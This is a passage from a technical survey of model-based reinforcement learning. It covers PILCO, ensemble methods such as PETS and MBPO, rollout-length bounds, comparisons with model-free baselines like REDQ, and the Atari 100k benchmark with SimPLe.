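His remedy was to let the plan disagree with the model. An ordinary planner requires each planned state to be exactly what the model predicts from the previous one. Atkeson instead added a penalty to the cost at each step,

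λ |xₖ₊₁ − f(xₖ, uₖ)|²,

where f is the learned model and λ sets how strongly the plan must follow it. He tested this on a real robot arm that had to swing up a hanging pendulum held in its hand. The robot first copied a human demonstration, but the pendulum did not get even halfway to upright. Atkeson fitted a model to the data from that attempt and planned a new movement, which raised the pendulum a little more. After another round, the third attempt succeeded. Values of λ from 100 to 100,000 worked about equally well. Learning failed with λ at zero, because the model then had no influence on the plan, and planning failed when λ was too high.

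In *PILCO*, Deisenroth and Rasmussen (2011) use "model bias" for the assumption that a learned model resembles the real environment accurately enough. They credit the point to Schneider, to Schaal, and to Atkeson and Santamaría (1997), in *A Comparison of Direct and Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, though neither Schneider's paper nor Atkeson's uses the phrase. *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Continuous-State POMDPs* (2016) explains more precisely that model bias typically arises when an agent selects one model from the many that fit its data and then treats it as certain. Fewer data leave more models that fit, so the bias is worst in the first few trials, when a model should save the most samples.

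Researchers have also tried to limit the effect of model errors by using the model for less. In *Using Inaccurate Models in Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel, Quigley and Ng (2006) obtained near-optimal performance from a crude model and a small number of real trials. They ran each policy in the real system to measure how good it was, and added time-dependent corrections to the model to account for its discrepancies. They used the model mainly to work out how to change the policy.

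### How PILCO learns

Schneider's averaging requires a grid, and a grid grows too fast. Two more state variables with 10 levels each would multiply his 9,801 points by 100. PILCO, short for "probabilistic inference for learning control", averages over model uncertainty without one. It repeats the following loop:

1. The agent applies random forces for a short trial and records the transitions.
2. It fits a probabilistic model to all the transitions collected so far.
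3. It uses the model to predict the distribution of states at every step of a trial under the current policy, and from this the expected total cost.
4. It computes how the expected cost changes with each policy parameter, adjusts the parameters, and repeats steps 3 and 4 until the cost stops falling.
5. It runs the resulting policy for one real trial, adds the new transitions to the data, and returns to step 2.

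The model in step 2 is a Gaussian process, a method of fitting a smooth curve that also gives an error bar at every point. It rests on a kernel, a formula for how closely the outputs at two inputs should be related. PILCO uses

k = α² exp(−d²/2),

where α is the typical size of the output and d is the distance between the two inputs. The agent measures this distance in length-scales, a length-scale being roughly how far an input must move before the output changes substantially. It sets the length-scales, α and the noise level to the values that make the observed data most probable.

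Suppose the agent has a single noise-free observation, with output y. At a distance of 0.1 length-scales, the Gaussian process predicts 0.995y with a standard deviation of 0.10α. At 1 length-scale, it predicts 0.61y with a standard deviation of 0.80α. At 3 length-scales, it predicts 0.01y, and the standard deviation is almost exactly α, its value with no data. In PILCO, the inputs are the state and the force, and the output is the change in one state variable. Far from the data, the model therefore predicts no change, with a wide error bar.

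Step 3 has to carry these error bars through a whole trial. PILCO describes the agent's knowledge of the state at each step by a bell curve, with a mean and a covariance matrix. The next state is then uncertain for two reasons, and the variance of the predicted change is the sum of two parts:

- the model's own variance, averaged over the states in which the system may be;
- the variance of the model's central prediction across those states.

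The true distribution of the next state is usually not a bell curve, so PILCO computes its exact mean and covariance and uses the bell curve that matches them, a method called moment matching. This approximation can be poor early in learning. For example, if some simulated trials swing the pendulum up on the left and others on the right, a single bell curve has to cover both. But once the pendulum can get near the target, a wide spread raises the expected cost, so learning favours policies whose trajectories stay close together, which a single bell curve approximates better.

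Every operation in step 3 is a smooth formula, so in step 4 the agent can differentiate the expected cost with the chain rule, carrying the derivatives forward from each time step of the predicted trial to the next. The resulting gradient is exact for the approximated cost and needs no random sampling, whose noise would grow quickly with the number of policy parameters. The gradient also includes a term for the covariance, so a change to the policy can lower the expected cost by moving the predicted state closer to the target or by changing how uncertain that state is.

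### When uncertainty helps

Whether PILCO favours or avoids uncertainty depends on the cost function. For the simulated cart-pole, the cost of one step is 1 − exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance from the tip of the pole to its upright position and σ is 0.25 metres. This cost is close to 1 except near the upright position, where it falls towards 0.

The pole is half a metre long, so when it hangs down, its tip is 1 metre from the target. In a one-dimensional version of the problem, if the agent predicts this position with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, the expected cost is 0.999. With a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the expected cost falls to 0.91, because the tip is more likely to be near the target. When the predicted position is at the target, the narrower prediction has the lower expected cost, 0.07 compared with 0.55. Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen explain in *Gaussian Processes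 for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (2015) that minimising expected cost therefore makes the agent explore unfamiliar states when it is far from the target and avoid them when it is close, without any exploration bonus.

In Schneider's task, the same kind of averaging produced only caution, because a surprise could incur a penalty of 1,000,000. PILCO is also cautious when surprises carry large penalties. With an added penalty for hitting obstacles, its policy stayed well clear of them while the model was uncertain and never hit one, even during training.

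### Results

| Task | State variables | Policy parameters | Real or simulated experience needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole swing-up, real | 4 | 305 | 17.5 s |
| Cart with double pendulum, simulated | 6 | 1,816 | 60–90 s |
| Unicycle, simulated | 12 | 28 | 20–30 s |
| Stacking one foam block, real robot arm | 3 | 16 | 50 s |

In the first task, the pole starts hanging down, and the agent must swing it up and balance it in the middle of the track. An early note, *Bayesian Inference for Efficient Learning in Control* (Deisenroth and Rasmussen, 2009), reported the 17.5-second figure. It also describes how the agent corrects its model after each real trial exposes the wrong predictions the policy relied on, as in Sutton's maze with the blocked path.

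Deisenroth and Rasmussen compared PILCO's cart-pole result with those of seven earlier methods that also learned from scratch, published between 1999 and 2010. All seven needed at least ten times as much interaction as PILCO. Two of them only had to balance a pole without swinging it up, an easier task than PILCO's. Two others also learned a model of the dynamics, so having a model does not by itself explain the saving. The comparison is rough because the figures come from papers that used different set-ups.

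The agent needed 20 to 30 trials to learn a single policy that swings up and balances a double pendulum, which is a pole with a second pole hinged to its end. Engineers usually design a separate controller for each stage. The unicycle has the most state variables but needed little experience, partly because it only had to stay upright and a linear policy with 28 parameters was enough. Its trials were also short, since each ended when the unicycle fell. In 1,000 test runs, the learned policy kept it upright about 93 percent of the time. Some failures were unavoidable because the motors were too weak to recover from the most extreme starting positions. Deisenroth and Rasmussen knew of no other method that had learned either task from scratch, so they had no baseline for these results.

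The robot arm shows that the method tolerates poor hardware. The arm cost about $370, and a tap on its base made its gripper swing by about 2 centimetres. It had no sensors for its joint positions, so the agent had only the block's position from a depth camera. The agent learned to place each block in about 10 trials, and needed 230 seconds of experience in total to learn to build a tower of five.

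### Learning without the error bars

To test whether model uncertainty mattered, Deisenroth and Rasmussen repeated the simulated cart-pole experiment with the same Gaussian process but used only its central predictions. The agent never learned the task. In the later paper, Deisenroth and colleagues reported success rates of 94.52 percent with model uncertainty and 0 percent without it.

The failure starts with the first trial. Random forces make the hanging pole sway but almost never bring it near the upright position, so the agent has no data from there and must extrapolate to plan a swing-up. Far from the data, the model's central prediction falls back towards no change, and without an error bar the agent plans as if that prediction were certain. The simulated trajectories become essentially arbitrary and don't come close to the target. The cost is almost exactly 1 at every point along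 them, so a small change to the policy barely affects it, and learning stops because the gradient vanishes.

When the model's predictions include error bars, a lack of data gives a wide distribution of predicted states, some of which reach the target. The gradient then shifts the policy to increase that share. The next real trial collects data from states closer to the target, even if the trial fails.

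Schneider's deterministic planner followed a path that looked good only because of the model's errors, whereas the PILCO agent without error bars found no promising path. The ablation is strong evidence that accounting for model uncertainty helps an agent explore, but weaker evidence about model exploitation. It also tested only one way of discarding the uncertainty, on one simulated task. Atkeson's robot learned a swing-up from point predictions alone, but a human demonstration had shown it where to look for a solution.

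A milder change to PILCO is to replace moment matching with a linear approximation of the model around the mean state. This runs 5 to 10 times faster but tends to make the predicted distributions too narrow. The success rate fell from about 95 to 83 percent on the simulated cart-pole and from about 95 to 80 percent on a double pendulum with two motors. Deisenroth and colleagues attribute the drop largely to the underestimated variance, which leaves the policy stuck in poor solutions more often.

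### Limits

PILCO treats the model's error as independent noise at every step. Schneider made the same assumption and admitted that it was wrong, because a smooth model that errs at one step will probably err in the same direction at the next. If the model misplaces the cart by 1 centimetre per step in random directions, the typical error after the 25 steps of a simulated cart-pole trial is 5 centimetres, but if the direction is always the same, it is 25 centimetres. PILCO can therefore be too confident about long predictions. Moment matching usually overestimates uncertainty, and in Deisenroth and Rasmussen's simulations the predicted distributions were usually wide enough, but the two errors may not cancel on other systems.

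The kernel also assumes that similar states and forces lead to similar changes. This holds for a swinging pole but not for a foot hitting the ground, where a millimetre of height can separate free fall from a sudden stop. Sensor noise also causes problems, because the method assumes that the agent observes the state directly. The agent improves its policy by following a gradient, so it may settle on a local optimum.

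The most restrictive limit is computation. Fitting an exact Gaussian process to n data points takes time proportional to n³, and each prediction step with moment matching takes time proportional to n². The PILCO experiments switched to a faster approximation after 300 points. An hour of data at 10 steps per second is 36,000 points, 120 times as many. Without the approximation, fitting the model would take about 1.7 million times as long as with 300 points, and each prediction step 14,400 times as long. The computation per prediction step also grows roughly with the cube of the number of state variables, so for the same amount of data, a step for the unicycle takes about 25 times as much computation as one for the cart-pole.

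Gaussian processes remain competitive on small mechanical systems, where a few minutes of data are enough. MC-PILCO, a successor to PILCO that predicts trials by random simulation, won one of the two tracks at the second "AI Olympics" robotics competition in 2024. The task was to swing up and balance a real double pendulum with a motor only at the middle joint. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Athletic Intelligence* (2025), MC-PILCO learned from very little real data and usually recovered when people pushed the pendulum with a stick. AR-EAPO, a model-free method, won the other track, in which the motor was at the shoulder. *Learning global control of underactuated systems with Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Turcato, Calì and colleagues, 2025) describes the MC-PILCO entry for the third competition. Computing time is still a concern, and *Accelerating Model-Based Reinforcement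 Learning using Non-Linear Trajectory Optimization* (2025) proposes to shorten it by starting MC-PILCO from a policy found by a simpler planner.

For larger problems, researchers replaced the Gaussian process with neural networks. *Improving PILCO with Bayesian Neural Network Dynamics Models* (Gal, McAllister and Rasmussen, 2016) used a network with uncertain weights, so that computation grows only linearly with the number of trials. Ensembles of ordinary neural networks later became more common, and made it practical to learn from the hundreds of thousands of transitions that a simulated walking robot requires.

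## Simulated walking robots and short model rollouts

Researchers next applied learned models to simulated robots that walk, hop or swim. The robots are simulated in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and most of the tasks come from OpenAI Gym, a public collection of test environments. Hopper has one leg, Walker2d has two, Ant has four, HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane, and Humanoid has a torso, arms and legs. The reward is mostly forward speed. Trials in MuJoCo take only computing time, but researchers count them as if they were trials of a physical machine. MuJoCo serves as the real environment, so a "real step" is a step in MuJoCo and a "simulated step" is a step in the agent's learned model.

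### From Gaussian processes to neural networks

PILCO's Gaussian process is computationally demanding and assumes smooth dynamics. A neural network can represent sudden changes, and its prediction time does not depend on the amount of training data. But neural networks overfit when data are scarce, as Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) explain in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*.

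An ordinary network also lacks the error bars that PILCO depended on. Designers can train a network to output a bell curve instead of a single value, but training determines the curve's width only where there are data. Chua and colleagues warn that the width is arbitrary elsewhere.

### Policies that exploit a single network

*Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues, 2018) starts with the simplest method. The agent collects real data, fits one network to predict how the state changes, improves its policy on experience simulated by that network until the predicted return stops rising, and repeats. This worked badly on the harder robots. On Swimmer, a simple swimming robot, the predicted return rose during policy training while the real return fell.

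Testing the network on held-out data does not prevent this kind of overfitting, because policy training moves the agent towards new states where the network's errors raise the predicted reward.

Kurutach and colleagues stopped differentiating through the learned model, because it was not trained to have accurate derivatives. They used it only as a simulator for trust-region policy optimization (TRPO), a model-free method that limits how far each update can move the policy. This made training more stable, but the policy still exploited the model's errors.

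The other change, an ensemble of networks, addressed the policy's exploitation of model errors. The networks learn from the same data and differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the training examples. At each simulated step, the agent picks one network at random to predict the next state, so a policy gains little from a mistake that only one network makes. After every five updates, the agent tests the policy in each network separately. If fewer than 70 percent of the networks predict an improvement, it soon stops training and collects more real data.

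Performance kept improving as the ensemble grew from 1 network to 5, 10 and 20, most clearly on HalfCheetah and Ant. Choosing among the networks at random also mattered. When the agent used the mean or median of their predictions instead, the policy still overfitted, and on HalfCheetah its performance fell late in training. An averaged prediction is in effect a single model, and the policy can exploit its errors.

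Kurutach and colleagues also tried using the true return to decide when to stop training the policy, though a physical robot could measure that return only by running more trials. This worked less well than the ensemble check because it made the agent too cautious, so the agent explored less and learned a worse model. An agent that can still act in the real environment can learn from trying a plan that fails, as in Sutton's blocked maze.

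The full method, ME-TRPO, matched model-free methods with about a hundredth of the real data. But the tasks were easier than the standard ones, because episodes lasted 100 or 200 steps instead of the usual 1,000, which limited compounding error, and the agent was given the reward function. Saving data also required more computation, and a run took between 10 hours and four and a half days on one graphics processor.

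### Planning with an ensemble

Chua and colleagues' method, PETS, plans at decision time with an ensemble of five networks. Each network outputs a bell curve, which represents randomness in the system itself. The networks are trained on different random resamples of the data, and disagreement among them represents epistemic uncertainty.

At every real step, the agent does the following:

1. It samples a set of candidate action sequences.
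2. For each sequence, it simulates 20 copies of the robot. Each copy moves by random draws from one of the five networks, and the agent averages the predicted reward over the copies.
3. It samples new sequences close to those that scored well, and repeats this several times.
4. It carries out the first action of the best sequence, observes the real result and plans again.

PETS learned all four test tasks (a cart-pole, two robot-arm tasks and HalfCheetah) in fewer than 100 trials or 100,000 steps. For HalfCheetah, 100,000 steps are about 17 minutes of robot time. On that task, PETS needed 125 times fewer samples than proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular model-free method, and 8 times fewer than soft actor-critic (SAC), a newer one. SAC stores real transitions and learns from them repeatedly. It trains a critic to estimate Q(s, a) and an actor to choose actions with high estimates,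 with a bonus for keeping the choice random.

The learning curves make every method look slightly better than it was, because they show the best reward so far and hide any later decline. The comparison between types of model is more informative. Except on the cart-pole, ensembles of probabilistic networks did best, followed by a single probabilistic network, an ensemble of networks with point predictions, and a single network with point predictions. How the agent carried uncertainty forward through a plan mattered much less. On the cart-pole, a Gaussian process slightly outperformed PETS, but it was too slow to run on the larger tasks.

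Chua and colleagues tried to train a policy by differentiating through their ensemble, so that they would not have to plan at every step, but this did not work. A model-free method can train a policy on simulated rollouts without differentiating through the model, but the length of those rollouts still has to be chosen.

### How far to trust the model

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, derived a lower bound on a policy's real return. It uses two measures of error, both in total variation, like the error in the simulation lemma:

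- m is the model's average error on the states visited by the old policy, which collected the data, taken at the worst time step;
- p is the policy shift, the largest difference in any state between the old and the new policy's choice of actions.

For rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is

real return ≥ predicted return − 2γ(m + 2p)/(1−γ)² − 4p/(1−γ).

The agent can measure the model's error only on the old policy's data, so the proof has two steps. The first compares the new policy with the old one in the real environment. The second compares the old policy in the real environment with the new one in the model. Both steps include the policy shift, so it is counted twice.

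With γ = 0.99 and both errors at only 0.001, the subtracted terms total 59.8, and no return can exceed 100. The agent's return in the model would have to rise by that much before the bound guaranteed any improvement in the real environment. Most of the total comes from the factor 1/(1−γ)², as in the simulation lemma.

Janner and colleagues therefore considered branched rollouts. The old policy acts in the real environment up to some state, and from there the new policy acts in the model for k steps. The real return is then at least the return of this mixed rollout minus

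2[γᵏ⁺¹p/(1−γ)² + (γᵏ + 2)p/(1−γ) + k(m + 2p)/(1−γ)].

The first term shrinks as k grows, because a longer rollout depends less on where the old policy went. The last term grows with k, because each simulated step adds model error. Going from k to k + 1 steps lowers the bracket by γᵏp/(1−γ) and raises it by (m + 2p)/(1−γ). Since γᵏ is never more than 1, the increase always exceeds the reduction. The guarantee is therefore strongest at k = 0, which means not using the model at all.

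The reason is the term m + 2p, which allows the model's error to rise by twice the policy shift as soon as the policy changes. To measure how the error actually changes, Janner and colleagues trained a model on one policy's data, kept improving the policy without retraining the model, and recorded the model's error on each new policy. The error grew as the policies moved away from the data, but more slowly when the model had more training data.

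Let m′ be the model's error under the new policy. If the agent can estimate m′ directly, the penalty becomes, after simplification,

2[γᵏp/(1−γ)² + km′/(1−γ)].

An extra simulated step now lowers the bracket by γᵏp/(1−γ) and raises it by only m′/(1−γ), so the first step lowers the penalty whenever m′ is smaller than p. When γ is 0.99, p is 0.001 and m′ is half of p, the best rollout length is 69 steps, which reduces the penalty from 20 to 16.9. If m′ is instead a tenth of p, the best length is 230 steps and the penalty falls to 6.6.

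These lengths are only illustrations, because the theory does not fit the robots closely. Janner and colleagues measured the model's training loss against the Kullback–Leibler divergence between policies, as a stand-in for the quantities in the bound. MuJoCo's transitions are also deterministic, so the total variation distance between the true next state and the model's bell-curve prediction is always 1, its maximum, however accurate the prediction. The analysis supports using a model that generalises well, but Janner and colleagues still had to choose the rollout length by experiment.

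### Short rollouts from real states

The resulting algorithm is model-based policy optimization, or MBPO. It is a descendant of Dyna, whose planning step is a branched rollout of length 1. The agent repeats this loop:

1. It trains an ensemble of seven probabilistic networks on all its real transitions, to predict both the next state and the reward.
2. It takes a step in the real environment and stores the transition.
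3. It draws 400 states at random from the stored real ones. From each, it runs the current policy in the model for k steps, picking a network at random for each prediction, and stores the simulated transitions.
4. It updates the actor and critic 20 to 40 times with SAC, using the simulated data.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 many times before retraining the ensemble.

Branching allows the simulated rollouts to be much shorter than the task. To practise the 800th step of an episode, ME-TRPO would have to simulate the 799 steps before it. MBPO instead starts from a state that the robot actually reached at about that point, so it can learn the standard 1,000-step tasks from very short rollouts. Janner and colleagues lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15 on Hopper as the model improved, and up to 25 on Humanoid.

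On Ant, which was difficult for PETS, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after 3 million. It learned Hopper from the equivalent of 14 minutes of robot time and Walker2d from 40 minutes. Its final performance was close to that of the best model-free methods.

In tests on Hopper, single-step rollouts kept most of the benefit. The model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but these trained a worse policy than short rollouts did. At 500 steps, the predictions were too inaccurate for effective learning.

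Janner and colleagues also looked for model exploitation by comparing a trained Hopper policy's return in the model with its real return, and found the two closely correlated. On the other tasks, the model tended to underestimate the real return, the opposite of what the optimizer's curse predicts. A likely explanation is that a rollout of a few steps gives a policy little chance to reach states where the model is badly wrong. Underestimates were later found to cause MBPO's worst failures, even though they do not make bad plans look good.

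### The same saving without a model

MBPO differs from SAC in having a model and in updating its networks 20 to 40 times per real step, where SAC normally updates once. Janner and colleagues tested whether the extra updates alone explained the saving in samples. They ran SAC on Hopper with as many updates but no simulated data. It learned only slightly faster than usual, so they concluded that the model was necessary.

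Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning*, showed that another remedy works as well. When SAC makes 20 updates per real step, its critic overrates some actions much more than others, and the actor learns to choose the overrated ones. This is the optimizer's curse in the value estimates instead of the model. Their algorithm, REDQ, trains 10 critics on real data alone. Each critic learns to match the target

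r + γ min[Qᵢ(s′, a′), Qⱼ(s′, a′)],

where i and j are two critics drawn at random for each update, and a′ is an action that the actor chooses in s′. (The full target also includes SAC's bonus for randomness.) Taking the lower of two estimates counteracts the overrating. The actor then learns from the average of all 10 critics, which evens out their individual errors.

Chen and colleagues compared REDQ with MBPO on Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid, giving both methods 20 updates per real step. Averaged over the four tasks, REDQ's performance was 1.4 times MBPO's halfway through training and 1.1 times at the end. REDQ also had fewer parameters, and MBPO took about 75 percent longer to run.

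The measured saving from a learned model therefore depends heavily on the model-free method chosen for comparison:

| Model-based method | Model-free method | Tasks | Saving in real steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PETS | PPO | HalfCheetah | 125-fold |
| ME-TRPO | TRPO, PPO and others | six shortened tasks | about 100-fold |
| MBPO | SAC | Ant | 10-fold |
| PETS | SAC | HalfCheetah | 8-fold |
| MBPO | REDQ | four tasks | none |

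As in finite problems, a better model-free method closes the gap in sample efficiency. On the walking robots, much of MBPO's advantage over SAC seems to have come from learning more from each real transition, and simulated data is only one way to do that. These tasks do not test a model's other advantage, which is that the agent can reuse it for a new goal.

### Where simulated data does harm

Most of this evidence came from a few Gym tasks. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024) tested MBPO more widely in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, using their own version, which has single-step rollouts and runs about 40 times faster than the original. They compared it with SAC on six Gym tasks and 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with six runs per task. The suite also runs in MuJoCo and has its own hopper, walker and humanoid, as well as a four-legged robot.

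On the Gym tasks, MBPO again learned faster than SAC. With the same settings on the DeepMind tasks, it usually learned more slowly than SAC and at best kept pace with it. On six of the 15 tasks, MBPO never did better than a policy with random weights, while SAC improved steadily on all of them. Aligned Latent Models, another Dyna-style method with a different model-free base, showed the same pattern. It failed on the same six tasks but learned them well when Barkley and Fridovich-Keil turned off its training on simulated data.

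Compounding error cannot explain these failures, since no rollout was longer than one step. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tested several other explanations.

The model's error was measured relative to the size of the true next observation and reward. It settled well below 25 percent on the Gym tasks but was higher on the failing DeepMind tasks. On the two hopper tasks it exceeded 100 percent, so predicting zero for everything would have been more accurate. Mixing more simulated data into training lowered the return, and on the humanoid standing task even a small amount reduced it severely.

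*Poor tuning.* They tried 174 combinations of settings in 441 runs on two of the failing tasks. None gave consistent learning.

One experiment tested whether an inadequate model explained the failures by replacing the learned model with MuJoCo itself, restarted from stored states, so that every simulated step was exactly right. The agent then made progress on tasks where it had failed completely, but on four of the six tasks tested, it still did not consistently learn faster than SAC.

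After many updates, a neural network can become hard to train further. Periodically resetting the actor and critic let MBPO outperform SAC without resets on the two four-legged tasks. But resets also helped SAC, and when both used them, SAC did better than MBPO on most tasks.

The clearest clue was that the critic's estimates on the failing tasks often fell far below the true values or collapsed to almost zero. The extreme underestimates were much milder with the perfect model, so the learned model was probably their main cause. Such underestimates tend to persist, as in Sutton's maze, where the agent missed the shortcut.

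Barkley and Fridovich-Keil point out that DreamerV3, which trains its policy inside a different kind of world model, is among the most sample-efficient methods on the DeepMind suite. They do not conclude that learned models always fail on these tasks.

### Two faults and a repair

In a follow-up paper, *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025) traced most of the failures to two details of how MBPO trains its networks.

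Each network learns to predict the reward and the change in state together by minimising a single combined error. If the two quantities have very different scales, training can neglect one of them. On the humanoid standing task, the true rewards were well above zero, but the predicted rewards clustered near zero. Simulated transitions made up 95 percent of the critic's training data, so the correct rewards from real transitions had little influence, and the critic learned to assign low values to everything the robot did. Rescaling the rewards and states separately removed the error.

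The networks also predict the change in state instead of the next state itself. PILCO did this too, and it usually helps, because most of a robot's state barely changes from one step to the next. On the humanoid standing task, however, predicting the change made the networks' predicted bell curves much wider, so the simulated transitions were very noisy. Predicting the next state itself made the curves narrower.

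Neither change was enough alone. With both, MBPO outperformed SAC on five of the seven DeepMind tasks classified in the follow-up as complete failures, and it did as well as before on the six Gym tasks. The other two DeepMind tasks use a hopper with a touch sensor whose reading jumps when the foot lands, and a single bell curve represents that jump poorly. When Barkley and Fridovich-Keil removed the sensor, the repaired method matched SAC at standing but still did not match it at hopping.

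The follow-up also tested whether measuring uncertainty would have prevented the damage. M2AC, a variant of MBPO from *Trust the Model When It Is Confident* (2020), keeps only the simulated transitions on which the ensemble agrees most, and lowers their rewards in proportion to the remaining disagreement. MACURA, a later variant, rejects every transition whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. On the humanoid standing task, both did no better than a random policy until they received the same two repairs. Networks trained with the same flawed objective can all underestimate the reward, and their disagreement does not reveal this shared error. M2AC's penalty then makes the underestimate worse by lowering the predicted reward further.

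This evidence has gaps. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tested the two variants on one task, with one-step rollouts and without thorough tuning. They also identified the causes mainly on that task, partly from single runs. They compared the repaired MBPO with plain SAC, but not with REDQ or with SAC plus resets, which had been the stronger competitor in their first paper. The repair results also do not fit easily with the perfect-model test, in which MBPO often failed to outperform SAC even without model error. The choice of tasks may explain part of the difference, since that test included some on which MBPO had already learned fairly well.

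The case therefore supports a narrower claim than MBPO's first results suggested. Short rollouts control compounding error, and ensembles make it harder for a policy to exploit the mistakes of a single network. Neither protects the agent from an error that all the networks share at the first step. If the model is accurate, an agent trained on simulated data can need far less real experience than SAC, but nobody has shown on these tasks that it needs less than the best model-free methods.

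Recent work still branches model rollouts from real states. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats MBPO as the modern form of Dyna. *Counter-Dyna* (2026) applies short model rollouts to heating and cooling in buildings, where each trial takes time and energy. *WorldSample* (2026) generates variations on trajectories a physical robot has just carried out, and controls how much of this synthetic data is used to train the policy.

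## Atari games with two hours of play

An agent that plays a video game from the screen receives only pixels, so it must learn which parts of the picture matter. A simulated walking robot doesn't have to learn this because it receives its joint angles and speeds as numbers.

### The benchmark

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019) introduced a test of sample efficiency now known as Atari 100k. The agent may take about 100,000 steps in each of 26 games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. Each step lasts four frames and the console shows 60 frames per second, so this is just under two hours of play. The professional tester who set the human scores had practised for about as long (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023, *Bigger, Better, Faster*).

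Raw scores differ greatly between games, so researchers convert them to human-normalised scores:

(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score).

Scores are normalised so that a random policy gets 0 and the human tester gets 1. The mean over the 26 games can be misleading because a few games allow very high scores. In Breakout, a random policy scores 1.7 points and the tester scored 30.5. The agent EfficientZero scores 414, or 14.3 after normalisation, and this one game accounts for 28 percent of its mean. Many papers therefore also report the median or the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of all runs.

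Kaiser and colleagues kept only games in which their own method or an existing model-free method had beaten a random policy within 100,000 steps, so the benchmark leaves out the hardest games.

### Predicting the screen

In SimPLe, a method by Kaiser and colleagues, the agent first plays 6,400 random steps of the real game. It then trains a world model, a neural network that predicts the next screen and the reward from the last four screens and an action. It trains a policy inside this network with PPO and plays another 6,400 real steps with the new policy. The agent goes through this cycle of training and play 15 times, for a total of 102,400 real steps and 15.2 million simulated ones.

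A predicted screen has 8,400 pixels, most of them background. If the ball in Pong covered four pixels, a network that left it out would still get 99.95 percent of the screen right, but no agent could learn to play from its predictions. Kaiser and colleagues therefore stopped training on any pixel once the network gave the correct colour a probability above 97 percent. This step, which they found crucial, concentrated training on small, difficult areas.

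The games also contain events that the agent cannot foresee. In Kung Fu Master, the screen looks the same each time the player has beaten a group of opponents, but different opponents come next. A network that makes a single prediction tends to blur the possibilities together. SimPLe's network samples a few random bits before each prediction, which lets it produce a sharp image of one possible group.

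To limit compounding error, SimPLe starts its simulated rollouts from stored real screens and usually stops them after 50 steps. Rollouts of 25 steps worked about as well, and rollouts of 100 steps slightly worse. In the submarine game Seaquest, the agent did much worse when rollouts lasted 1,000 steps and did not start from random stored screens.

Kaiser and colleagues compared SimPLe with Rainbow, a model-free method that combines several improvements to Q-learning. On more than half of the games, Rainbow needed over twice as much data to reach the same score, and on Freeway it needed more than ten times as much. SimPLe's advantage was limited to small amounts of data. By 500,000 steps, PPO trained on the real games scored about as well. SimPLe also played poorly, with a median score of 0.14.

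### Replayed data as a model

Kaiser and colleagues had tuned Rainbow for a million steps of play, so van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019) retuned it for 100,000 in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* Their agent updated its network after every step instead of every fourth, passed credit back over 20 steps instead of 3, and began learning after 1,600 steps instead of 20,000. It reached SimPLe's median score after 70,000 steps and beat SimPLe in 17 of the 26 games. Kaiser and colleagues then improved SimPLe, after which each method won 13 games. As with MBPO and REDQ on the walking robots, most of the saving disappeared when the model-free method was improved.

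Van Hasselt and colleagues had expected this result. Rainbow, like SAC, learns from transitions stored in a replay buffer. Van Hasselt and colleagues argue that the buffer is itself a kind of model, because given a state and an action that the agent has tried, it returns the reward and next state that followed. The table in Sutton's maze worked the same way. If a learned model were perfect and the agent used it only for those same states and actions, it would return the same reward and next state as the buffer. An imperfect model used this way can therefore hardly do better than the buffer, and it takes more computation.

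A learned model can also destabilise learning in a way that replay does not. Van Hasselt and colleagues illustrate this with two states in which every reward is 0, so both are worth 0. The agent estimates their values as w and 2w, where w is the one number it can adjust. From either state, the agent is equally likely to move to the first or the second, so the average estimate for the next state is 1.5w. With γ = 0.99, the agent corrects both estimates towards 1.485w. If w is positive, a correction in the first state raises w and a correction in the second lowers it. If the agent makes half its corrections in each state, w shrinks to 0, as it should. If it makes more than about 68 percent of them in the first state, w grows without limit.

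The fault is a mismatch between the states whose values the agent updates and the states its transitions lead to. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that this cannot happen when an agent evaluates a policy with a linear value function and replays whole stored episodes uniformly, because every state in the buffer then appears as often as the stored transitions lead to it. A learned model may keep predicting states that are rare in the buffer, so the agent relies on their values without correcting them. Even a perfectly accurate model can cause this problem, so it differs from model bias.

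A replay buffer becomes outdated if the environment changes, and it has no record of what an untried action would do. It is also of little use for planning the next move, because the current screen may never have occurred before. Van Hasselt and colleagues therefore recommend using a learned model to choose actions. If the plan is wrong, acting on it exposes the error, as in Sutton's blocked maze.

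They also suggest planning backwards, by predicting which state and action could have led to a known state. A wrong prediction then changes the value of an imaginary state, which does less harm than changing the value of a real one. In a small grid world, backward planning learned faster than forward planning, but it ended slightly behind replay when the grid world had no randomness.

### Objective mismatch and value equivalence

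SimPLe trains its network to predict pixels but uses it to score points. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls this general problem objective mismatch. The agent fits its model to make the observed data as probable as possible, then uses it to maximise reward, and doing well at the first task does not guarantee doing well at the second. A later survey, *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023), reports that a model's accuracy is often uncorrelated with the quality of the actions chosen with it.

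One remedy is to require only those predictions that affect the agent's value estimates. Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, defines this requirement through the Bellman update. For a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state, the update gives each state s a new number:

the average of r + γv(s′),

where the agent chooses its action by π, and the environment or the model supplies the reward r and the next state s′. A model is value equivalent to the environment, for a given set of policies and functions, if it gives the same update as the environment for every policy and function in the set.

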